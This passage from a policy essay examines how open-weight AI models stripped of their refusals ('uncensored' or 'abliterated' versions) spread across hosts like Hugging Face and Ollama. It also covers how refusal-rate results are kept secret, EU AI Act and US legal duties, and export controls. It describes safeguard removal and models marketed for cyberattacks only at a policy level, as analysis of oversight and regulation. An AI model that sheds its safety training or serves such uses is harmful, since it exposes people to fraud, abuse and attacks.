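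A seller can also get a better figure by choosing how to word the requests. In the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark pilot, compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending only on the request's stated purpose.

### Z.AI's embargo on software flaws

Z.AI's embargo covers details of flaws in other people's software, not the test results of its own model. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, its ledger listed 2,436 flaws, of which 53 were public. It rated 1,097 of the total as critical or high severity. The public entries named the affected software, such as the Linux kernel, FreeBSD and Apple's Safari, and gave official identifiers that administrators could look up. The overview page gave no date for publishing the rest.

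If none of the hidden flaws had been fixed by the day of the announcement, the maintainers would have had to fix about 170 a day to finish before Z.AI released the weights two weeks later. They may have had fewer left to fix, because Z.AI could have reported many of the flaws weeks earlier.

After the weights were released, the embargo had the same weakness as the seller's NDA. Anyone with suitable hardware could use GLM-5.3 to look for the same flaws in the same programs. Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

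Some software maintainers had already begun to doubt embargoes of this kind. In April 2026, a participant in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* argued that maintainers should treat any flaw found by asking a language model as publicly known, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Lang (2026), of Red Hat, offered further evidence for this view. A few weeks later, Coopersmith (2026), of Oracle, observed that other maintainers receiving large numbers of reports, including the Linux kernel's, seemed to agree.

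They are probably right about flaws that a model finds easily. Other flaws may take thousands of runs to find, and an attacker doesn't know which programs to search. Publishing all 2,383 entries would have saved attackers that work. The embargo still had some value after 28 August, though less with each week that other people spent searching.

Anthropic's programme sets clearer limits on secrecy. It tells maintainers about flaws privately and publishes the details when a set disclosure window closes. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. With so few known fixes, a short embargo can easily end before maintainers have finished their repairs.

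Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also describes a way to prove that a secret finding exists. Before contacting the maintainers, Anthropic publishes a hash of the finding, which is a string of characters that a program calculates from a document. Changing one letter of the document produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the text. When the window closes, Anthropic releases the document, and anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the text is unchanged. Anthropic never removes a hash. If it withdraws a finding before publication, readers see only the hash, a date and a note that the finding was withdrawn.

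A model seller could do the same with its safety results, publishing a hash before the sale and the full report six months later. It would need to add random text to the report before hashing it, because otherwise anybody could calculate the hashes for all 501 possible scores on a 500-request test and see which one matched. The method would prove that the seller hadn't changed the report, but not that it had hashed every test it ran.

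### Legal limits on gag clauses

American law restricts some of these agreements. An early case is *New York v. Network Associates*. Network Associates sold McAfee antivirus software, and its discs and download pages carried a notice forbidding customers to publish reviews or disclose test results without its consent. The company invoked the ban after a magazine published an unfavourable review of one of its security products, and New York's attorney general sued. In 2003 a state trial court ordered the company to stop using the wording because it presented the ban as one of several "rules and regulations", which could deceive customers into thinking that the law imposed it.

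The court did not hold that every ban on publishing tests is void. AIxFun's licence openly states the clause as AIxFun's own restriction, so the reasoning in *Network Associates* applies to it only loosely.

Congress went further in the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids terms in a standard sales contract that bar or penalise an individual customer's review of the product. The Act also covers a "performance assessment" or similar analysis, which seems to include a refusal-rate test. Offering a contract with such a term is itself unlawful, and the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce the ban.

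For an American who buys a model from AIxFun, the ban on disparaging it is therefore probably void where it covers honest reviews. The Act leaves defamation claims alone, so the half of the clause that bans defamation can stand. It also lets a contract protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from someone else. A buyer who measures a model on their own computer hasn't obtained the result from the seller, though a seller might still try to claim this exception.

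The Act protects only individuals, so a company that buys a model to test it may get no help. It applies to contracts used in selling or leasing goods or services, so it is doubtful that it covers free downloads. It also doesn't cover NDAs that testers negotiate individually, or contracts with employees and independent contractors. It probably wouldn't protect OpenAI's bounty testers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits what the largest AI developers can keep confidential. It covers "frontier developers", which train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and adds rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. When one of these larger companies releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, security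 or public safety, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. An NDA with a tester doesn't exempt the company from these requirements.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could still keep many results private, including those on everyday harms such as harassment, which the Act doesn't define as catastrophic risks.

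Hobbyists who modify models use far less computation than SB 53's threshold. A common estimate of the number of calculations needed for training is 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens. Training Tern-8B's 8 billion weights on 10 million tokens of case notes would take the nurse about 5 × 10^17 calculations, roughly one 200-millionth of the threshold. SB 53 therefore doesn't require the sellers who are hardest to check to publish anything.

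The same law protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting a breach of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Outside testers on contract don't appear to be covered, and the law doesn't protect an employee who takes the same information to a newspaper. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects anyone, not only employees, from trade-secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

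In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two broader promises, which they called "safe harbours". The legal one is a promise not to sue people who test a company's models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. The technical one is a promise not to suspend those people's accounts, with an independent check on who qualifies.

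The technical promise matters most for hosted models, because nobody can suspend a downloaded copy. For a gated open-weight model, the nearest equivalent would be a promise not to refuse researchers access, or end their licences, for publishing unwelcome results. AIxFun could make that promise by deleting "or disparaging" from its licence. A safe harbour could still let a seller require researchers to keep dangerous prompts private and to give the seller a fixed period to respond before they publish.

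## Can a modified model be withdrawn once it has been copied?

A tester who publishes a bad safety result may also ask the host to take the model down. The host can do that quickly, but only on its own site, and even there several other copies may remain under different names.

### What a host can do

*Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, from the policy archive ConductAtlas, quotes the steps that Hugging Face may take after reviewing a report. Staff can ask the uploader to change the content. They can also stop ranking it, label it as unsuitable for some audiences, restrict interactions, disable access, or suspend or close the account. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) also lets the company remove content at its sole discretion and close an account with or without cause.

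| Action | What it stops | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Disable a repository | New downloads from that page | Other accounts' copies, other sites and files people already have |
| Ban an account | Downloads of everything it published there | Copies that other accounts made, and the person, who may return under a new name |
| Act on a copyright notice | Downloads from the pages in the notice | Every page the sender didn't find |
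| Add a gate | Downloads by people who won't accept the conditions | Ungated copies, and anyone who clicks |
| Lower the ranking or add a label | Some chance discoveries | The file and any direct link to it |

Adding a gate isn't among the steps the policy lists, though the list is not exhaustive.

Anyone can report a repository from a menu on its page. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, this opens a public discussion, so a report may alert people who want to copy the repository before it is removed. A removal can be temporary. In *Illegal or restricted content* (no-mad), a staff member flagged a Space, which is a web app that runs a model in the browser, because its gallery broke the rules. The owner could still edit the Space and could ask for reinstatement after cleaning up the gallery or adding safeguards. This is a sensible way to deal with a bad gallery, but it doesn't help when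 the problem is the model itself.

Copyright notices suit only some disputes. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, if an uploader files a valid counter-notice, Hugging Face informs the complainant, who then has 14 US business days to take legal action. Meta was willing to send notices over LLaMA in 2023. But a developer that releases its model under MIT or Apache 2.0 allows others to publish modified versions, so it usually has no infringement to complain about, even if a version is harmful.

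A modifier who regrets publishing a model is in a similar position. Suppose the nurse discovers that Tern-Vet gives dangerous doses for cats and deletes it. Making the repository public gave every user a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy and adapt it through Hugging Face's services. ConductAtlas' *Public Repository Irrevocable User License* records that this clause was still in the terms in May 2026. Even if the nurse closes the account, Hugging Face promises to delete only the nurse's own repositories, within about 90 days, so the volunteer's compressed version can stay up.

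### Three hosts and their rules

Hugging Face has no general ban on uncensored models. Stokel-Walker explains in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that the company's content policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. The policy also forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company described consent as a core value and said it preferred to let users and repository owners resolve conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary".

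One clause could reach further, because it requires users to take appropriate steps before uploading anything to minimise the risk that people could use the upload to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. An uploader would struggle to show they had done this for a model that refuses almost nothing. However, ConductAtlas labels the clause as a duty on Australian users, so it may apply less widely than its wording suggests.

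In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned all models designed to reproduce a real person's likeness, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. It had first tried making such content harder to find and stopping creators from earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Because the ban is based on a model's subject, a reviewer can apply it without guessing what the uploader intended, but it also covers models with lawful uses, such as satire of politicians.

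Ollama runs a library from which people can install a model with one command. In its *Terms of Service*, Ollama says it doesn't guarantee that a model's replies are accurate or suitable, and tells users to check a reply before relying on it for a critical decision. The library carries well-known uncensored models, including the Dolphin family.

Because Hugging Face's rule on cyberattacks depends on what a model is designed for, an uploader's description can matter as much as the weights. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had openly marketed for offensive cyber work. Stokel-Walker found in November that the same account still offered another uncensored GLM-5.3 behind a gate, as well as an "unrestricted" Kimi model. Other accounts' models that were also marketed for attacks were still up. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about the difference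 in treatment. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* describes an earlier inconsistency, in which the company acted on models of one president but left similar models of another.

### The 10a Labs study

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026), from the company 10a Labs, is the most detailed account of how uncensored models spread. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 terms in several languages and reviewed everything that 15 prolific modifiers had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then sorted these into types and rejected about 30% as irrelevant.

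The final count was 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of them made only one. Modifiers and repackagers were mostly different people, as 24% of the accounts that made originals also repackaged models.

Repackaging was much more concentrated. The account mradermacher had published 2,905 copies, or 36%. Triangle104 had published 936 and RichardErkhov 364, bringing the three accounts' combined share to 52%. The accounts aren't fully independent, because RichardErkhov says it belongs to "Team mradermacher". The team takes public requests for models to convert and has had about 3,000 discussions with users.

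Each original has 2.4 copies on average, but the number varies widely. Other accounts made roughly 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from huihui-ai, or about nine each, while the remaining originals averaged about two. The average could be 2.4 even if most models had no copies, for example if six models out of ten had none, two had one, one had two and one had 20. Removing an original could therefore make an obscure model unavailable on the host, but it would have little effect on the availability of a popular one.

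Venice.ai, which sells hosted access to many AI models, commissioned the creator of the Dolphin models to make an uncensored version of a Mistral model with 24 billion weights. Garcia and colleagues found 73 repackaged copies of this popular model on Hugging Face, posted by the same accounts that convert hobbyists' models. They also found 77 GitHub projects that used either the model or Venice.ai's paid service. Venice.ai could close a customer's account at any time, but to withdraw the model it would have to persuade the owners of the 73 copies, or Hugging Face, to delete them.

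The study also searched 44,705 candidate repositories on GitHub and identified 1,643 applications that integrated, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that exploits the lack of safeguards. The last purpose is broad enough to include things many people would not call malicious. The other 75% were ambiguous. The applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) in total, or seven each on average, so most probably had few users.

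Nobody checked a sample of the AI classifier's decisions by hand, and the study reports no error rate. Mistakes could change the main figures. For example, if 300 of the supposed originals were copies, the ratio would rise from 2.4 to 2.7. The study also counts repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and it leaves out private repositories and other hosts such as the Chinese site ModelScope.

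### Why the counts of uncensored models differ

A year earlier, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) had counted 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models (abliteration is one method of making a model uncensored), compared with about 600 in 2024. The two sources' figures measure different things, so together they don't show a trend.

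| Source | Period or date | Count | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Up to 9 September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models with certain words in their names, tags or descriptions, including copies |
| Garcia and colleagues | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets, as sorted by GPT-5 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed under one method |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | More than 6,500 | Models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" |

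Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed". Somebody can make a role-playing model without weakening its refusals, so the search probably caught some models that weren't uncensored. It would also have missed any uncensored model whose maker used none of the terms. The count of 3,471 originals is much lower mainly because it excludes repackaged copies.

The tenfold rise that NPR reported probably overstates the growth in uncensored models as a whole, because many modifiers switched to abliteration from other methods. But Garcia and colleagues estimate that production still rose from about 89 originals a month before November 2025 to 338 a month afterwards, when a new tool had automated the work.

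A label is also only a rough guide to behaviour. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for five unmodified ones. The modified models still refused about a quarter of the time.

### The models that Civitai banned

Civitai banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies, which didn't want to be associated with non-consensual pornography. The site gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord, and some shared software that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. Many of the models were adapters, which are small and quick to copy.

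In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 models previously on Civitai had reappeared on Hugging Face. Most were of female celebrities. The uploaders gave them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. People used a separate website to match the old Civitai pages to the new copies.

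404 Media found the copies with the help of two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, who had a list of the deleted models and the hash of each file. A host could use a similar list to find copies even if they had been renamed, because renaming a file doesn't change its hash. It would catch only exact copies, but people archiving thousands of files have little reason to alter each one.

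Hugging Face didn't reply to 404 Media. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still up more than a week later. They included one made for sexual images of a teenage-looking likeness of an actress, which clearly broke Hugging Face's policy. Transformer sent the company links to the models it had reviewed. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed only some of them and had not banned the most prolific uploaders. Transformer soon found many more models from the same accounts. A spokesperson said that staff were always working to identify such content and asked people to report it, but didn't say whether the company was proactively searching for it.

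The episode shows how quickly a community can move models that one host has banned, but not that the ban failed. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, so the copies 404 Media reported were roughly a tenth of them. Others may have survived elsewhere, and archivists may have saved the most popular ones first. Even so, anyone looking for a particular person's model had to know about the archive, and the model might not be in it.

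### Is removal futile?

Garcia and colleagues argue that removing an original model does not meaningfully reduce its availability, because repackaged copies remain on other accounts and in other libraries. Their example is Triangle104, an account whose profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers had collected their data. They write that copies of the account's 936 repackaged models persist elsewhere. This is likely for the popular ones, but the researchers do not report how many survived or how many people still download them.

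Even if a host finds every copy, someone can make a new uncensored version from the base model. Several people had already done this with GLM-5.3 by the time Hugging Face removed the version marketed for attacks. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for making uncensored versions, told NPR that he was working to keep the tool accessible in case hosts took such models down.

The same study also contains the best argument for removal. If three accounts publish half of the copies, a host could affect much more of the supply by acting on those accounts than by pursuing a thousand modifiers. Ollama may matter even more. The instructions of 43% of the GitHub applications mention Ollama, while 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family alone is used in 30% of the applications, which Garcia and colleagues attribute mainly to its place in Ollama's library.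 If Ollama removed Dolphin, existing installations would keep working, but new users following the old instructions would get an error. Determined programmers would find another copy, but some casual users would presumably give up.

Garcia and colleagues also note that the number of applications began to rise quickly in mid-2025, months before the production of uncensored models did. They infer that ease of installation drives use more than the number of available models does. That is plausible, but models were also improving at the time, and AI was making all kinds of applications easier to write.

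Download counts give mixed support to the idea that repackagers supply most modified models. Sokhansanj found that the top five accounts received 60.6% of tracked downloads of uncensored models, and mradermacher alone received 21.5%, or over 9.2 million. (The abstract attributes about 60% to the top 5% of accounts, but that would be 65 accounts, and the top 20 already had 85.8%.) Yet among models whose compression level was clear, compressed models made up 47.5% of repositories and only 10.1% of downloads. The study also reports 2.76 million downloads for all models in GGUF, the most common compressed format, which is hard to reconcile with the 9.2 million for mradermacher, an account that specialises in compressed copies. A host that wanted to reduce use of these models would do better to rank accounts by its own download records than by how many copies they have published.

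Banning a large repackager would also affect people who have nothing to do with uncensored models. The RichardErkhov account has converted more than 26,000 models. About 1.4% of them (364) are uncensored copies, and a ban would remove the rest too. Disabling only the uncensored copies would be fairer, but a host would need a clear rule about which models to remove, and Hugging Face doesn't have one.

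Removal is most useful when the host also runs the model. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) put image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face for a week and recorded the requests. The Spaces only returned an error message, and the researchers hadn't advertised them for sexual content. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those sought to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in a photograph. An AI model classified the requests, and the researchers checked some by hand. They also had an AI model review the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video, and found that only 3% checked their output for explicit content.

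If Hugging Face disables a Space, the people using it lose the tool immediately, as with any hosted access, though they can look for another. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face how many such tools it had identified and removed. The company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards but maintained that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hugging Face could disable a Space that a researcher had already reported without doing either.

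### What evidence would settle it

Judging whether a removal worked requires knowing how many people obtained the model from all copies before and after, and how many would have obtained it without the removal. Suppose an uncensored version of Tern-8B gets 10,000 downloads a month, half from one repackager and half from other pages. The host bans the repackager, and the next month the other pages get 8,000 downloads. Over the same period, downloads of a similar model that nobody removed fall by 10% because newer models have come out.

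Without the ban, Tern's version would probably have had about 9,000 downloads, so the ban reduced the total by 1,000, or 11%. The repackager would have had about 4,500 of the 9,000, and 3,500 of those moved to other pages. A result like this would mostly support the view that removal is futile. If the other pages had stayed at 4,500, the ban would have halved downloads for that month, though it would take several more months to see whether the effect lasted.

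No study of this kind seems to exist, and the public data make one difficult. Hugging Face shows downloads only for the past month and for all time, and once a model's page is gone, outsiders can't recover its figures unless they saved them beforehand. Sokhansanj also notes that the number of downloads isn't the number of users, since the same person may download a model again for each new cloud machine. The figures also leave out copies shared by torrent or private message.

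The available evidence suggests that removal cannot withdraw a popular model but can make it harder to find and use, especially when the host acts early, looks for identical files and also removes the tools that are easiest to use. Whether that prevents much harm depends on how many harmful users are casual ones, and download counts alone are not enough to estimate that number.

Hugging Face could answer part of the question from the internal download logs that Longpre and colleagues used. Those logs should show what people downloaded after Triangle104's models disappeared.

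## What can public law reach after download?

Hugging Face usually decides for itself whether to remove a model. A legislature can require removal, and it can impose duties on people who never saw a gate or a licence.

Tern's terms probably bind only the nurse, because a private promise binds only the person who made it, but a statute binds everyone within its territory. If the vet used Tern-Vet to write fraudulent reports, a Spanish prosecutor could charge the vet with fraud without proving that the vet had agreed to Tern's terms, that Tern owned the weights, or even which model wrote the reports.

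Statutes have limits too. The authorities still have to notice the offence and find the offender, and a Spanish court has little power over someone in a country that won't cooperate. Banning a model also leaves downloaded copies working as well as before.

### Who the law can act on

| Party | How visible it is | What a statute can demand |
|---|---|---|
| First publisher | Very visible, because it wants people to use the model | Testing, documentation and safeguards before release |
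| Modifier | Often only an account name, though the model is public | Documentation, or a ban on publishing certain models |
| Host | A known company with staff and an address | Removal after a report, and records of uploads |
| Cloud provider | A known company that bills its customers but may not know which models they run | Identity checks, and an end to service for offenders |
| Business that deploys the model | Visible to customers, though it may hide the base model | Safe products and honest descriptions |
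| Person who commits the harmful act | Often unknown until a victim comes forward | Criminal penalties and compensation |

The easiest parties to find are mostly companies that intend no harm, so regulators often have to choose between the party they can reach and the one most to blame.

How far public law can reach after download depends partly on the model's size. Most users of a very large model such as GLM-5.3 will rent computers or pay for hosted access, so a company will have a record of them. The farm vet's copy runs on a laptop and leaves no such record. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to act. This argument is good for large models but much weaker for small ones.

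Hosts already have some legal duties. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material that users upload unless it learns of the material and fails to act quickly. It must also give people a way to report such material, though it has no general duty to search for it. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what their users post, but whether this covers model weights seems to be untested. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, but victims can't use it to have the model that made the images removed.

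### When a gate or licence costs a developer its EU exemptions

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. If Tern uploads Tern-8B to Hugging Face, Tern, not Hugging Face, is the provider, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises its main effects, which include later deadlines for high-risk AI systems. The regulation did not amend the articles that contain the duties for general-purpose models and the open-source exemptions from those duties.

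The Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Suppose Tern trained Tern-8B on 15 trillion tokens. At 6 calculations per weight per token, training took 7.2 × 10^23 calculations, so Tern-8B counts as general-purpose. That total is well below 10^25, above which the Act presumes a model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties to assess and reduce it.

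Tern must therefore keep technical documentation for the authorities and give other documentation to businesses that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. As a Californian company, it must appoint a representative in the EU.

A free and open-source release can excuse Tern from both kinds of documentation and from appointing a representative, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. To qualify, Tern must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and its licence must let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

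| Tern's choice | Effect on the exemptions |
|---|---|
| Charging for the model, or charging only businesses | Tern loses them |
| Allowing only non-commercial or research use | Tern loses them |
| Requiring another licence above a certain number of users | Tern loses them |
| Forbidding redistribution | Tern loses them |
| Requiring credit, or the same licence on later copies | Tern keeps them |
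| Banning specific dangerous uses | Tern can keep them if the bans are proportionate and objective |
| Checking users' identities for security | Tern can keep them if the checks don't unfairly discriminate |
| Collecting email addresses for marketing | Tern loses them |

The rule about personal data complicates gating, because even Hugging Face's standard gate collects email addresses. The Commission treats a requirement to hand over personal data like a payment, unless the owner uses the data strictly for the model's security and makes no commercial gain from it. Tern could probably keep an email list to warn people about security faults, but sending them a newsletter about its paid services would put the exemptions at risk.

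These are the European Commission's interpretations. Its *General FAQ* states that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

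For ordinary fine-tuning, this mostly depends on how much data the modifier used. If the modifier retrains all the weights, the number of weights is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the modifier crosses the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Tern-8B, that means more than 5 trillion tokens. The nurse used 10 million tokens of case notes, one 500,000th of that amount, and the volunteer did no training, only compressing the model.

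If a modifier cannot know or estimate how much computation went into training the original model, the Commission uses a threshold of a third of 10^23 calculations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk. For a model with 8 billion weights, the lower threshold equals training on about 700 billion tokens, still far more than a hobbyist would use.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its test. Cursor's Composer 2 may be one that does. If its base model, Kimi K2.5, accounted for a quarter of the total computation, as Cursor's Lee Robinson said, then Cursor's own training used three times as much computation as Kimi K2.5's, which is nine times the threshold. Cursor would then have a provider's duties in the EU if Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model.

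The test would normally miss uncensored models, because people can remove a model's safety training with very little computation. Even an uncensored version of the most capable open-weight model would normally fall far below the one-third threshold. One could argue that it still meets the underlying standard, because its systemic risk has changed significantly and the computation test is only indicative. But the Commission's FAQ suggests otherwise, since it describes modifiers as becoming providers specifically when they exceed the threshold.

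The Commission's reasoning leaves more of the responsibility with the original developer. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change a model's systemic risk. This suggests that a developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the removal of refusals, and account for them before release.

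### Applying both rules to Tern-Noir

Suppose the fictional seller of Tern-Noir is a one-person business in Canada that has customers in the EU and charges $15 for access to a gated repository. It made the model by training Tern-8B on 200 million tokens of crime fiction, which took about 10^19 calculations. The threshold is about 25,000 times higher, so the seller is not a provider and has none of the duties described above. The price and the restrictive licence make no difference under these rules, because they affect only whether a provider is exempt from some of those duties.

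If the seller had trained on 6 trillion tokens instead, it would be a provider, but only for its own changes. It would have to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the new data and summarise that data. Because it charges $15, it would lose the exemptions, so it would also need to appoint an EU representative. Making the model free would not be enough to regain the exemptions, because the licence might still forbid redistribution. The Commission disregards payments between microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and a small turnover, but many buyers of a crime-writing model are private individuals, whose purchases this would not cover.

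In practice, the rules on payment matter mainly to base developers and large modifiers. Small sellers of gated models fall outside them, because few businesses that can afford to train on 6 trillion tokens will sell models for $15.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (whichever is higher), and require the provider to recall the model from the market. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A recall order could make Tern close its page, but Tern still couldn't retrieve the vet's copy.

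### A ban with no size threshold

The July amendments also added a ban that can apply to a modifier of any size. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material.

A supplier breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce such output. A supplier can also break it if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. This second rule could apply to a general image generator whose developer never meant it for this use. When people get round the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. The regulation gives open-source release as an example of what to take into account. A developer of open weights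 would presumably have to do more before release, since it could correct only later versions.

The Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to banned ones. But the ban covers AI "systems", and a weights file can't be used without other software. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* ("The EU now regulates what AI may create"), thinks the ban may cover someone who modifies a model and supplies a finished system for making such images, but is less sure about someone who distributes only weights. The ban therefore applies much more clearly to a web app that undresses people in photographs than to an adapter made for the same purpose. If the ban does cover the adapter, a host that receives a report about it would have to act quickly or risk liability.

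Alexandersson also writes that the ban applies to private individuals who use these tools. That seems too broad, because the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. National criminal law would have to cover people who make such images for personal use.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), but for small businesses, Article 99 of the Act uses the lower figure. A seller with a turnover of €40,000 would face a fine of at most €2,800, which may be less than it earned from the banned product. Prosecution under ordinary criminal law could be a stronger deterrent.

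The Commission has also questioned Google, Apple and Meta about how nudification apps reach users through their platforms, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Export controls and chokepoints

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad or share with foreigners. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints, meaning stages that many users depend on and only a few companies control.

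Khawam begins with a case in which the developer still controlled the weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Tern could not have disabled the copies of Tern-8B that people had already downloaded.

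The department's legal basis was disputed. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether using a hosted model counts as an export. One argument for the department is that foreign laboratories can extract some of a model's abilities by questioning it systematically, as Anthropic has warned. But US export rules don't treat theoretical access as a release of technology. They also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States, although a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

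Publishing weights gives the recipient far more than hosted access does, but it can take the model outside the export rules. Those rules generally don't cover publicly available software that people can pass on without restriction. The Biden administration took the same approach in January 2025 when it proposed controls on the weights of the most advanced models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule covered only closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

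Export rules might still apply to a gated model if its licence forbids buyers to share the file, because the seller may not have published it in the sense the rules require. For an ordinary model, this would probably matter only for sales to embargoed countries, since most software needs no export licence for other destinations.

The clearest point of control is before publication, when one company has the only copies and a government can ask it to wait. Afterwards, the main one left is access to computers. Customs officers can inspect shipments of advanced chips, and cloud providers can refuse customers. These controls matter for a model of GLM-5.3's size but would not affect the farm vet.

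According to one article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. According to a second, shutting down American open-weight development would send users to Chinese models without slowing China's progress. That view gained some support in June, when Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's directive and published the weights within days.

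### Are weights speech?

A US law requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

The best precedents for developers come from disputes in the 1990s over publishing encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government could still regulate what the code does if it had a strong enough reason. Weights are a harder case because people don't write them line by line and can't read them.

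Courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly and justify any refusal, and that a court must review the decision promptly. A licensing system for weights could copy these safeguards fairly easily. For example, the agency might have 30 days to show a judge why Tern should not publish. The deadline would also protect developers from an agency that never replied, which matters because a model may be out of date within months.

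A law against using AI for fraud mostly avoids the problem, because fraud is illegal whether or not the software is speech.

### What a ban would involve

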